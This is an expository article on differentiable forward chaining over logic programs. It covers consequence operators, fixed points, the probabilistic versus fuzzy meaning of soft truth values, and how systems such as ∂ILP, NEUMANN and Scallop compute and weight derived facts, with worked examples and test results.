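# Differentiable forward chaining and message passing over logic programs: how uncertainty is carried into derived facts

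## Forward chaining over a logic program

Forward chaining starts from known facts and applies if-then rules to them until nothing new follows. Differentiable forward chaining adapts this method for use with neural networks. It gives each fact a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false, and makes every reasoning step a smooth function of those numbers. Training can then use the error in a conclusion to adjust the rules or the network that supplied the facts. Some systems carry out the steps by message passing on a graph whose nodes are facts and rules, where each node repeatedly updates its number from those of its neighbours. Differentiable forward chaining is part of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. It builds on ordinary two-valued forward chaining, whose theory logicians worked out in the 1970s and 1980s.

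### Facts, rules and grounding

A logic program has a fixed vocabulary of constants, which name individual things (a, b, c), and predicates, which name properties and relations and take a set number of arguments. An atom is a predicate whose arguments are constants or variables, as in edge(a,b) or edge(X,b). By convention, constants and predicates begin with a lower-case letter and variables with an upper-case one. An atom without variables is called a ground atom, or fact, and is either true or false. For example, edge(a,b) is true if an edge leads from a to b.

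A rule, also called a clause, has one atom as its head and a list of atoms as its body. The head holds whenever all the body atoms hold. A rule with an empty body is simply a known fact. Two rules are enough to define which points of a directed graph one can reach from which others:

- path(X,Y) if edge(X,Y)
- path(X,Y) if edge(X,Z) and path(Z,Y)

The first rule turns every edge into a path. The second puts an edge in front of a path already found, and because the predicate path occurs in both its head and its body, the rule can be applied to facts it derived earlier. Suppose the graph has five points, a to e, and five edges: edge(a,b), edge(b,c), edge(b,d), edge(c,e) and edge(d,e). Two paths lead from b to e, one through c and the other through d.

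A rule with variables is shorthand for a set of ground rules, such as "path(a,e) if edge(a,b) and path(b,e)". Grounding produces this set by replacing the variables with constants in every possible way. With five constants, the first rule, which has two variables, gives 25 ground rules, and the second, which has three, gives 125. Most of the 150 are useless, such as "path(a,a) if edge(a,a)" for a graph with no such edge, but they can't be identified from the rules alone. The set of all ground atoms, called the Herbrand base, has 50 members here, 25 possible edges and 25 possible paths.

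These counts grow quickly. With a hundred constants, the second rule alone has a million ground instances. Evans and Grefenstette (2017) describe ∂ILP, an early differentiable forward chainer from DeepMind, in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. ∂ILP needed so much memory that they limited predicates to at most two arguments.

The count is finite because the program contains no function symbols, which can build new terms without end, such as f(c), f(f(c)) and f(f(f(c))). Datalog, which *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) calls the simplest logic programming language, leaves them out. Evans and Grefenstette also exclude them so that forward chaining always terminates. NEUMANN, the message-passing reasoner in *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2023), allows function symbols but keeps the set of terms finite by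 limiting how deeply the symbols can nest.

### The consequence operator and its least fixed point

In 1976 Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski described forward chaining as the repeated application of a single function. Apt (1987), in *Introduction to Logic Programming*, calls it the immediate consequence operator and writes it T_P, where P is the program. It takes a set of facts I and returns what the rules derive from I in one step:

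T_P(I) = { A : some ground rule of P has A as its head, and all its body atoms are in I }

Many later authors, including Evans and Grefenstette, and Shindo and colleagues, use a variant that also returns the facts in I. The choice makes no difference when the program contains its own facts as rules with empty bodies, because T_P then derives them again in every round. It matters when the facts come from outside the program, for example from a camera. Given the five edges as input and only the two path rules as the program, the original operator returns five path facts and drops the edges, so the next application returns nothing. The variant keeps the edges, so the derivation can continue.

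A fixed point is a set of facts that T_P maps to itself. Forward chaining finds one by starting with the empty set and applying T_P repeatedly. The argument that this must succeed has three steps.

The operator is monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. A rule fires when certain atoms are present, and adding more atoms does not remove them. The argument covers only programs without negation, because a rule that requires an atom to be absent can stop firing when that atom is added. The empty set is contained in T_P of the empty set, and repeatedly applying T_P to both sides preserves the containment, so each stage is contained in the next.

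The set of derived atoms must stop growing because there are finitely many ground atoms. Each round either adds at least one atom or changes nothing, in which case it has reached a fixed point. The number of rounds therefore cannot exceed the number of ground atoms. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) and *Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) both cite this bound as classical.

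The fixed point reached in this way is the smallest one. Let J be any fixed point. The empty set is contained in J, so by monotonicity T_P(∅) is contained in T_P(J), which is J. Repeating this step shows that every later stage is also contained in J, so J contains everything that forward chaining derives.

When a graph contains a cycle, the least fixed point may not be the only one. Suppose the edges are edge(a,b), edge(b,c) and edge(c,a), and no edge touches a fourth point k. Adding path(a,k), path(b,k) and path(c,k) to the set of facts gives another fixed point, even though no route to k exists, because the second rule derives each of the three from the next one round the cycle. Iteration from the empty set never produces them, because each can be derived only after another of the three. The iteration still terminates. In Evans and Grefenstette's worked example of this graph (without k),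 each of the three rounds after the edges adds three path facts, the last three being the round trips path(a,a), path(b,b) and path(c,c), and the next round adds nothing.

The same set of facts can also be defined as the smallest set of ground atoms in which all the rules hold, known as the least Herbrand model, or as the set of all ground atoms that can be proved from the program. Tiwari and colleagues point out that because the three definitions agree, one can speak of "the meaning" of a program without ambiguity.

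### The five-edge program, round by round

With the five edges already in place, the rounds run as follows. (Counting from the empty set would put one more round in front, in which the edges themselves appear.)

| Round | New facts | Ground rules behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | path(a,b), path(b,c), path(b,d), path(c,e), path(d,e) | the first rule, once for each edge |
| 2 | path(a,c), path(a,d), path(b,e) | the second rule, with edge(a,b) and path(b,c); with edge(a,b) and path(b,d); and, for path(b,e), both with edge(b,c) and path(c,e) and with edge(b,d) and path(d,e) |
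| 3 | path(a,e) | the second rule, with edge(a,b) and path(b,e) |
| 4 | none | |

The least fixed point contains 14 of the 50 ground atoms, the five edges and nine paths. Only ten of the 150 ground rules ever fire. Three rounds suffice, far fewer than the bound of 50, because the depth of the derivations determines the number of rounds. Tiwari and colleagues remark that forward chaining is breadth-first search for reachability programs. Here, each round finds the pairs of points whose shortest connection is one edge longer than in the round before, so a chain of a hundred edges would take a hundred productive rounds.

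Ten firings produce nine facts because two ground rules derive path(b,e), one through c and one through d. Only one ground rule with path(a,e) as its head fires, but it uses path(b,e), so path(a,e) also has two derivations from the edges, both of which use edge(a,b). In two-valued logic, a second derivation does not change a fact's truth value, but it does affect how much each edge matters. Removing edge(b,c) eliminates path(b,c) and path(a,c) but leaves path(a,e) derivable through d, whereas removing edge(a,b) eliminates every path out of a.

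Backward chaining starts from a question such as path(a,e), finds rules whose head matches it, and tries to prove their bodies the same way until it reaches known facts. It can ignore facts irrelevant to the question, but it may search forever on a program where forward chaining stops. Apt gives a three-clause path program with a single edge whose search tree is finite if the search always picks the first open atom and infinite if it always picks the last.

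### What a gradient is for

A programmer who knows the rules and the facts can run T_P to its fixed point and read off the answers without any learning. It is harder when some part must be learned from examples, because neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient describes how a tiny change in each adjustable number would affect the loss. Training then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

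Sometimes the rules are known and a network has to supply the facts. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, give an example about weather. A network receives a temperature and a pressure, 18 °C and 998 hPa, and predicts whether the day is cloudy. One rule derives rain from clouds and humidity, and two more derive wetness, one from rain and the other from a sprinkler. If the training data record only whether things got wet, the network has no labels for clouds. But a wrong conclusion about wetness is some evidence about the clouds, and the network could learn from it if a gradient passed backwards through the rules.

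In other applications, the facts are known and the rules must be found, which is the task of inductive logic programming. In the five-edge graph, a learner would receive the edges, the nine path facts as positive examples and the other sixteen path atoms as negative examples. It would have to find rules that derive all nine positive examples and none of the negative ones. Evans and Grefenstette describe an established method that generates candidate rules from a template, gives each rule an on/off switch, and has a solver search for a setting of the switches that fits the examples. With N candidates there are 2 to the power N settings. Tiwari and colleagues use a template of 40 candidate rules for data on Florentine families, which allows about a trillion programs but only 4,104 different least fixed points. If some examples are mislabelled, the intended rules no longer fit the data and an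 exact search rejects them. In ∂ILP, Evans and Grefenstette replaced the switches with continuous rule weights and trained these by gradient descent. In 2017 the system performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the training labels wrong.

Learning perception and rules together is harder because neither can rely on the other's output. Earlier rule learners mostly avoided the problem by using a perception network already trained on labelled facts. In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026) regard this as label leakage. Their system, NeurRL, cuts a time series into short pieces and groups similar pieces into clusters that serve as facts. It trains the clustering and the rules together, using only the class label of the whole series.

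### Why the step function blocks it

T_P as it stands passes no gradient in any of these cases. Its central operation tests whether all the body atoms of a rule are present. One can compute this by counting the body atoms that are present and comparing the count with the length of the body. The comparison is a step function, which is 0 below that length and 1 at or above it, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

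Suppose a network examines an aerial photograph of five towns and scores each pair, and the program admits an edge when the score is above 0. The photograph's only label is that one can drive from a to e. The network scores the road from a to b at −0.3, so edge(a,b) is absent, forward chaining never derives path(a,e), and the answer is wrong. Raising the score to −0.2 still leaves the edge out, so the derived facts and the loss stay the same. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, multiplies the derivatives of all the operations between a network weight and the loss. The threshold's derivative is zero here, so the product is zero and the weights don't change, however large the error. The zero gradient also doesn't show that the missing edge(a,b) caused the error, or that a missing edge(b,c) would not have affected this answer. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics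 with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) describes the same problem for formulas about a system's behaviour over time, and *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) describes it for a layer of logical rules that classifies human movements.

Trial and error is a poor substitute. One could flip an input fact and rerun the program to see whether the answer improves, but 25 possible edges allow more than 33 million different inputs. A flip that improves the answer may also set the fact to the wrong value. If the network has missed all three edges that touch b, restoring only one of them does not let the program derive path(a,e), but adding edge(a,e), a road that does not exist, does so by the first rule.

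The network can be trained even if the reasoner is not differentiable. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists the belief that the reasoner must be differentiable among the field's common misconceptions and describes several alternatives. Abductive learning uses the label and the rules to infer a set of input facts consistent with both, then trains the network with those facts as labels. In the road example, it could infer that edge(a,b) was probably there. Another method, I-MLE, leaves the discrete solver unchanged, calls it repeatedly on slightly perturbed inputs, and estimates a learning signal from the differences between its solutions.

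Differentiable forward chaining instead changes the operator, replacing the step with a smooth function. According to Mejri, the test inside T_P is discontinuous, so any smooth replacement introduces some approximation error, and a sharpness parameter controls how much.

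## What a number attached to a fact can mean

The right smooth replacement for T_P depends on what its inputs and outputs mean. Suppose the network that processes the aerial photograph of five towns gives edge(a,b) the soft value 0.7. That number could be a probability, a degree of truth or just a score.

### Probability, degree and score

If 0.7 is a probability, it measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim that is either true or false, such as that a road links a and b. Such probabilities can be tested over many cases, because a road should exist in about 70% of the cases given 0.7. Visiting the site would show whether the road exists, and the probability would then become 0 or 1.

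If 0.7 is a degree of truth, the fact it is attached to is vague. For example, a rutted track between the two towns might count as a road only to some extent. Visiting the track would leave the number at 0.7, because nothing about the track is unknown. Fuzzy logic deals with vague statements such as "Petr is young", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*. In *Fuzzy logic and probability*, Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) remark that if "uncertainty" means degrees of belief, fuzzy logic does not deal with uncertainty at all.

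A neural network's output need not fit either reading. The last layer usually squeezes an arbitrary number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is a probability in the sense above only if the network is calibrated, meaning that facts it scores 0.7 are true 70% of the time. Uncalibrated scores may only rank the input facts, which is not enough to rank conclusions when scores are multiplied. Suppose one route consists of roads scored 0.9 and 0.5, and another of roads scored 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying ranks the first route higher, by 0.45 to 0.42. If the 0.5 were 0.4 instead, the four roads would be in the same order, but the second route would rank higher, by 0.42 to 0.36. Taking the smaller score on each route ranks the second higher in both cases, because the minimum depends only on order, but it ignores every road except the weakest.

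### The distribution semantics

The probability reading needs a rule that leads from the probabilities of input facts to those of derived facts. Poole and Sato supplied one in the early 1990s, and it became known as the distribution semantics. Each input fact f is true with probability p(f), independently of the others. A choice F of true input facts therefore has the probability

P(F) = product of p(f) over all f in F × product of 1 − p(f) over all f not in F

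Ordinary forward chaining from F gives a possible world, the set of all facts that hold if exactly the input facts in F are true. The success probability of a fact is the sum of P(F) over all worlds that contain it.

Derkinderen and colleagues work this out for a version of their weather program with probabilities fixed at 0.25 for cloudy, 0.8 for humid and 0.5 for sprinkler. As before, rain needs both cloudy and humid, and wet needs rain or sprinkler. The three input facts, each true or false, give eight possible worlds.

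| True input facts | Derived facts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.075 |
| cloudy | none | 0.025 |
| humid | none | 0.3 |
| cloudy, humid | rain, wet | 0.1 |
| sprinkler | wet | 0.075 |
| sprinkler, cloudy | wet | 0.025 |
| sprinkler, humid | wet | 0.3 |
| sprinkler, cloudy, humid | rain, wet | 0.1 |

The probabilities of the five worlds that contain wet add up to 0.6. Within each world, every fact is either true or false. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes probabilistic logic as a layer on top of Boolean logic, and fuzzy logic as an alternative to it.

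A shortcut gives the same answer here. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.8 gives 0.2 for rain, and the probabilistic sum of 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6. This works because rain and sprinkler depend on different input facts, and it fails when derivations share them. Listing the worlds always works, but each additional uncertain fact doubles their number. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) gives this growth as the reason fuzzy logic takes less computation.

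A neural network's output can replace a fixed probability. In DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic language with neural networks, the output c of a cloud classifier is used as the probability of cloudy. The probability of wet is then 0.5 + 0.4c, a smooth function, so gradients can be passed back through it to the classifier. But using c as a probability does not make it calibrated. If the classifier outputs 0.7 for a set of days and only half of them are cloudy, the program gives wet a probability of 0.78 when the correct value is 0.70.

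### Why two probabilities do not fix their conjunction

In fuzzy logic, the values of the parts determine the value of the whole, a property called truth-functionality. The degree of "Carles is tall and Chris is rich" depends only on the degrees of its two halves. A forward chainer that stores one number per atom needs this property because it has only the body atoms' numbers when it applies a rule.

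Probability is not truth-functional, because the probabilities of two events do not determine the probability of their conjunction. When someone tosses a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 0.5, but their conjunction has probability 0. The conjunction of heads with itself has probability 0.5, and the conjunction of heads on one coin with heads on another has probability 0.25. Any value from 0 to 0.5 is possible. If a point is chosen at random on a line of length 1, it has probability 0.5 of falling in the left half and probability 0.5 of falling in any other stretch of length 0.5, and the probability of both depends on how much the two stretches overlap. No function of the two probabilities alone can therefore give the right answer in every case. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, conclude that degrees of truth cannot be probabilities. Their example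 is sunshine at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight, whose joint probability depends on more than the two separate probabilities.

Changing the conjunction operator changes which cases it gets wrong. If a fact has probability 0.7, its conjunction with itself should also have probability 0.7, but multiplication gives 0.49. The minimum gets this case right, but it gives 0.3 for the conjunction of the fact and its negation, which is a contradiction and has probability 0.

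What the two numbers p and q do determine is a range, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

*On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) derives bounds on the probability of a conjunction of two facts, A and B, with probabilities p and q. The conjunction implies each fact, so it cannot be more probable than the less probable one. It is false only if A or B is false, which has probability at most (1 − p) + (1 − q), so its own probability is at least p + q − 1. Every value between the bounds can occur. With n facts, the lower bound is the sum of their probabilities minus n − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The range therefore widens as a rule body or a chain gets longer. Two facts at 0.7 have a conjunction between 0.4 and 0.7, three between 0.1 and 0.7, and four between 0 and 0.7.

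The matching range for "A or B" runs from max(p, q) to min(1, p + q). If we know nothing about how the weather program's three input facts depend on each other, the probability of rain can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, and the probability of wet anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. Assuming independence narrows the range for wet to the single value 0.6.

### Independence, bounds or degrees

One response is to keep the independence assumption. It is less restrictive than it looks, because the distribution semantics applies it only to input facts, and the rules can make derived facts depend on each other. For example, a modeller who knows that one cloud could hide two roads can add the cloud as an input fact and use it in the rules for both roads. A modeller who does not know about the dependence cannot include it, and the resulting error can be large.

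*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy program for a patient with chest pain who has not yet had any tests. The program assigns a probability of 0.03 to an abnormal ECG and 0.02 to a high level of troponin, a blood marker. If the two were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.0006. But the program also assigns an abnormal ECG a probability of 0.9 given chest pain and high troponin, which makes the joint probability 0.018, thirty times as high. The probability of heart disease comes out at 0.07% under the independence assumption, while the true value lies between 1.5% and 2.1%.

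Their system, Praline, computes bounds instead. It treats the probability of each true-or-false combination of the correlated facts as an unknown, turns the user's specifications into constraints on these unknowns, and finds the smallest and largest probabilities the constraints allow for the conclusion. In one example, two routes lead from point 1 to point 7, and the user knows only part of how the edges correlate. The resulting range is 0.34 to 0.42. Treating all edges as independent gives about 0.42, the top of the range, because alternative routes that tend to fail together are less useful as backups. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the conclusion's probability here, whereas it underestimated it in the medical program.

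Exact bounds take a lot of computation because each additional correlated edge doubles the number of unknowns, which is already eight for three edges. Wang and colleagues therefore also offer a faster method that approximates the exact bounds to within a chosen tolerance, and have run it on programs with hundreds of thousands of facts. In *On A Theory of Probabilistic Deductive Databases*, Lakshmanan and Sadri let the user choose how to combine each pair of events, for instance as independent or positively correlated. They show that some of the resulting programs never reach a fixed point, although the two-valued versions always do. Another drawback of intervals is that they don't provide a single prediction for a loss function to compare with a label.

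The remaining option is to stop reading the number as a probability. Kettmann, Heyninck and Strass (2025), in *Approximation Fixpoint Theory as a Unifying Framework for Fuzzy Logic Programming Semantics*, describe a consequence operator for fuzzy programs that gives each atom the largest value any of its rules supports. For programs without negation, the operator is monotone, so it has a least fixed point, as T_P does. The calculus is consistent and needs no assumption about dependence, but it suits the photograph badly because the existence of a road is uncertain, not vague. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues call the use of fuzzy logic in neurosymbolic AI "relatively naive". They think most systems adopt it as a convenient smooth version of Boolean logic, and that the meaning of the values becomes less clear, especially over several steps of inference.

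Hájek and colleagues use both readings by treating "A is probable" as a vague statement whose degree of truth can equal the probability of A. They distinguish "A is probable and B is probable" from "A and B is probable". If A is heads and B is tails on one toss of a fair coin, the first statement has degree 0.5 when "and" is computed as the minimum, while the second has degree 0. A rule needs the second, because its head follows only when all its body atoms hold together. According to *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025), the NeuPSL system instead puts a probability distribution over whole assignments of fuzzy values.

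The number attached to a fact recognised in an image is best read as a probability. A reasoner that stores one number per atom can then be exact only where the facts it combines are independent. Elsewhere, its result is a guess within the Fréchet bounds.

### Probabilities combined with fuzzy operators

Many differentiable forward chainers mix the probabilistic and fuzzy readings. In a footnote, Evans and Grefenstette state that the values in ∂ILP are probabilities, not fuzzy degrees of truth. A few pages later they call the same values "fuzzy truth values" and combine them with a fuzzy conjunction, or t-norm. They chose multiplication as the t-norm because of the gradients it passes, and they take the maximum over alternative ways to satisfy a rule's body.

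In the ∂ILP paper's worked example, a rule can derive r(a,a) from two facts with values 1.0 and 0.1, or from two others with values 0.9 and 0.2. The products are 0.1 and 0.18, and ∂ILP assigns r(a,a) the larger, 0.18. If the four values are probabilities of independent facts, the probability of r(a,a) is 0.1 + 0.18 − 0.018 = 0.262. The maximum would be right only if the less probable derivation never succeeded without the other. ∂ILP nevertheless treats its final values as label probabilities when it computes the loss.

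Shindo and colleagues also write NEUMANN's output as a conditional probability, but compute it with log-sum-exp, which approximates the maximum. Li, Huang and Naik (2023) are more explicit in *Scallop*, which describes a Datalog-based language that lets the user choose how to combine values. They write that the values under its minimum-and-maximum option "do not represent true probabilities but are merely an approximation".

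Mistaking these values for probabilities does little harm when they are close to 0 or 1, where all these operators agree with two-valued logic. On error-free data, ∂ILP puts all the weight on one definition of each predicate unless training gets stuck. Ambiguous images can produce intermediate values, which can still separate positive from negative examples, but it would be wrong to report them as probabilities.

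### Three meanings of a rule weight

Rules carry numbers too, and what those numbers mean differs between systems. In ∂ILP, exactly two rules define each predicate, and every pair of candidate rules has a weight. A softmax, a function that turns any numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, converts the weights into the probabilities that each pair is the right definition. ∂ILP averages over all pairs at every step, so a pair's weight counts again each time. If the probabilities were taken literally, it would instead pick one program at random and run it to the end.

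NEUMANN multiplies the value that a ground rule passes to its head atom by the rule's weight. The weights need not form a probability distribution. To learn a program of two rules from three candidates, Shindo and colleagues make two soft choices, for example (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and merge them into weights of roughly 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which sum to 1.7.

Scallop treats a weighted rule as shorthand for the same rule with an auxiliary fact added to its body. This fact has no arguments and is true with the stated probability. The weight thus becomes the probability of an input fact, as in the distribution semantics.

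For example, suppose all edges in the five-edge program are certain and the weight is 0.9. In ∂ILP, that weight belongs to the pair of path rules, and the competing pairs derive nothing. In the other two systems, it belongs to the second path rule, and the first has weight 1.

| System | Meaning of the weight 0.9 | Value of path(a,e) after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP | probability that this pair of rules defines path | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73 |
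| NEUMANN | factor on each value the rule passes on | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, apart from the small error of log-sum-exp |
| Scallop | probability of one extra fact in the rule's body | 0.9 |

Running a randomly chosen program to the end would give 0.9 for ∂ILP as well. Fuzzy logic programming adds another meaning. Kettmann and colleagues treat a rule's weight as the degree to which the rule must be true, so the weight limits how much of the body's truth must reach the head.

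Scallop's reading may not be what its users intend. In an example by Li and colleagues, a grandmother's daughter is one's mother with 90% confidence. The auxiliary fact has no arguments, so all ground rules share it, and the rule holds for every family in 90% of worlds and for none in the rest. The sentence, however, suggests a rule with occasional exceptions, such as aunts. Representing such exceptions requires a separate auxiliary fact for each ground rule. In the five-edge program, the two routes from b to e would then fail independently, and path(a,e) would have probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

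## The consequence operator as tensor operations

Neural networks that compute T_P predate differentiable forward chaining by more than two decades. In 1994, Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke showed how to translate a program without variables into a three-layer network. As the survey *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* describes it, the input and output layers have one unit for each atom, and the middle layer has one for each rule. A rule's unit switches on only if all its body atoms are on, and an atom's output unit switches on if at least one rule with that head is on. One pass through the network therefore applies T_P once, and connections from the output layer back to the input layer repeat the step. For the five-edge program, the middle layer would need 155 units, 150 for the ground path rules and five for the edges, which count as rules with empty bodies.

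*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) calls this approach the CORE method and requires both T_P and the network to converge to a fixed point. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* notes that programs with cycles may fail to converge. For example, with the rules "p if q" and "q if p", a network that starts with only p on alternates between p and q forever. Starting with every unit off avoids the problem if the program has no negation.

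The 1994 network used step functions as its units, which pass no gradient. Later in the 1990s, Artur Garcez and colleagues replaced them with smooth sigmoid units so that backpropagation could train the network. But each connection still belonged to a ground rule, so training could strengthen "path(a,e) if edge(a,b) and path(b,e)" without strengthening the same rule for any other three points.

Programs with function symbols can have infinitely many ground atoms, too many for a network to give each its own unit. In 1999, Hölldobler, Kalinke and Hans-Peter Störr encoded a whole set of facts as a single real number, to which the nth atom contributes 4 to the power −n. The set containing atoms 1 and 3 becomes 0.25 + 0.015625 = 0.265625. T_P then becomes a function from numbers to numbers, and for acyclic programs a three-layer network can approximate it as closely as desired. Evans and Grefenstette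 call the result instructive but impractical, because it assumes unlimited precision. The thirtieth atom contributes less than 10⁻¹⁸, which is lost to rounding when added to the first atom's 0.25 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### Applying one rule in ∂ILP

∂ILP attaches its weights to rules with variables, so what it learns about one pair of points applies to every pair. Its valuation is a vector with one value between 0 and 1 for each ground atom, plus an entry for an atom that is always false. At the start, known facts have the value 1 and all other atoms have the value 0, unless a neural network supplies values in between.

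Before training, ∂ILP uses symbolic matching to find which facts could derive which atoms under each candidate rule, and stores the result in an index tensor, an array of positions in the valuation. Evans and Grefenstette illustrate this with the rule "r(X,Y) if p(X,Z) and q(Z,Y)" and two constants, a and b. The head atom fixes X and Y but leaves Z open, so each constant is a possible witness, a value of Z that might make the body true. For r(a,a), the index tensor lists the positions of p(a,a) and q(a,a) for Z = a, and of p(a,b) and q(b,a) for Z = b.

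The tensor has shape n × w × 2, where n is the length of the valuation, w is the number of witnesses and 2 is the number of body atoms. Here it is 13 × 2 × 2. Atoms that the rule cannot derive, such as p(a,b), have entries pointing to the always-false atom.

Applying the rule takes three operations. ∂ILP gathers the soft values at the listed positions, multiplies the two values for each witness, and takes the maximum over the witnesses. If X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of the index tensor and v is the valuation, the new value of atom k is

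F(v)[k] = max over m of v[X₁[k,m]] × v[X₂[k,m]]

In the worked example, p(a,a) is 1.0, p(a,b) is 0.9, q(a,a) is 0.1, q(b,a) is 0.2, q(b,b) is 0.8, and all other atoms are 0.

| Head atom | Product for Z = a | Product for Z = b | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(a,a) | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| r(a,b) | 1.0 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| r(b,a) | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
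| r(b,b) | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0 |

This is matrix multiplication with the maximum in place of the sum. If we write the values of p and q as two 2 × 2 matrices, ordinary multiplication would give 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 for r(a,a), and with more witnesses such sums could exceed 1.

### Mixing candidate rules and repeating the step

∂ILP generates its candidate rules from templates. A template sets how many variables may occur only in the body, and whether the body may use predicates that the program itself defines. Each of a predicate's two rules has its own template. Every rule has two body atoms and no constants. The generator discards candidates whose head atom reappears in the body or contains a variable that is not in the body.

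Evans and Grefenstette work through a task that differs from learning path from edge only in its names. The template for the non-recursive rule gives 8 candidates and the template for the recursive rule gives 58, for a total of 464 pairs. One of these pairs is the correct program, whose first rule is "path(X,Y) if edge(X,Y) and edge(X,Y)", because a rule with a single body atom has to repeat it. The repetition is harmless in two-valued logic, but it squares the edge's value when "and" is computed by multiplication.

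At each step, ∂ILP applies all the candidates to the current valuation. For each pair of rules, it takes the larger of the two values that they give an atom. It then averages over the pairs, using the softmax of their weights:

b[k] = sum over pairs j of s_j × c_j[k]

Here c_j[k] is the value that pair j gives atom k, and s_j is the pair's share in the softmax. ∂ILP then merges the result with the previous valuation by the probabilistic sum, v + b − vb, which can raise a fact's value each time the same derivation repeats. It runs for a fixed number of steps T, set by the template, and reads the value of the atom in the training example.

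Generating the candidates, matching atoms to rules and turning the known facts into a vector are discrete operations with no gradient, but they all happen before the weights are used. Everything between the weights and the loss is differentiable, apart from isolated points where two arguments of a maximum are equal, so backpropagation can adjust the weights. If a neural network supplies some of the initial values, the gradient reaches that network too.

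In a single step, the derivative of b[k] with respect to the weight of pair j is s_j × (c_j[k] − b[k]). For a positive example, gradient descent therefore raises the weights of pairs that give the atom a higher value than the average, b[k], and lowers the others. Because of the factor s_j, a pair with a tiny share receives a tiny gradient, even if it is the correct one.

Storing a weight for each pair of rules takes a lot of memory, and Evans and Grefenstette first tried a simpler model with separate weights for each template. For the path task, it would need 66 weights instead of 464. The model got stuck in poor solutions on the harder tasks, which they attribute to taking the maximum of the two rules' averaged conclusions, because the larger value overwrites the smaller one and information is lost.

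### Tests of ∂ILP

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. In one task, it learned from two graphs which points lie on a cycle and was tested on a third. It solved this task by inventing an auxiliary predicate that amounts to "path", so that a point is cyclic if a path leads from it to itself. In another task, it learned rules for divisibility by three from the numbers 0 to 6, and these rules hold for numbers of any size.

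Evans and Grefenstette compared ∂ILP with Metagol, then a leading symbolic rule learner. With a limit of 24 hours per task, ∂ILP solved all 20 tasks and Metagol solved 17. Metagol went into infinite loops on the other three, where a recursive rule pattern met a cycle in the data. The score does not show that ∂ILP is the stronger learner overall, because the two systems need different kinds of templates and Evans and Grefenstette chose tasks that fit into ∂ILP's memory. Metagol could also solve problems that were too large for ∂ILP, including one about chess strategy.

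A task also counts as "solved" if only some training runs succeeded. Over 200 runs with different random starting weights, ∂ILP found a correct program every time on 11 tasks, but only 10% of the time on divisibility by three and about half the time on two others. The recommended remedy is to train perhaps 100 times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. Choosing by training loss is safe against overfitting because every candidate is a general rule. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that 100 independent runs all fail is less than one in 30,000, but the remedy multiplies the computation needed for training by 100.

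How much label noise ∂ILP tolerates depends heavily on the task. Evans and Grefenstette tested this on six of the tasks by moving a fixed share of the positive examples to the negative ones and vice versa, keeping the same labels wrong throughout training. At 10% wrong labels, they report a perfect answer on five in the text, but their results table shows zero error on only four: predecessor, less-than, list membership and undirected edges. The error is 0.005 for connectedness, which they may have counted as perfect, and 0.065 for the "son" relation. At 20%, the mean squared error ranges from 0.005 for less-than to 0.171 for "son".

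Another test applied ∂ILP to images. A network pretrained to classify handwritten digits processed two images, and its output probabilities became soft values for atoms such as image1(3), meaning that the left image shows a 3. The only label was whether the left number was smaller than the right. The input also included the successor relation, which links each number to the next. One of ∂ILP's solutions defines less-than recursively as the transitive closure of successor.

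Evans and Grefenstette then withheld all images of certain pairs of integers, so that a learner might have examples of 2 < 3 and 3 < 4 but none of 2 and 4 together. ∂ILP still performed well with 70% of the pairs missing. An ordinary neural network, which received the classifier's outputs for both images, became steadily worse as more pairs were missing. The comparison favours ∂ILP, because the ordinary network had no successor relation to generalise from. The digit classifier was also frozen. When they instead trained its last layer together with the rules, the classifier sometimes learned a permuted numbering of the digits.

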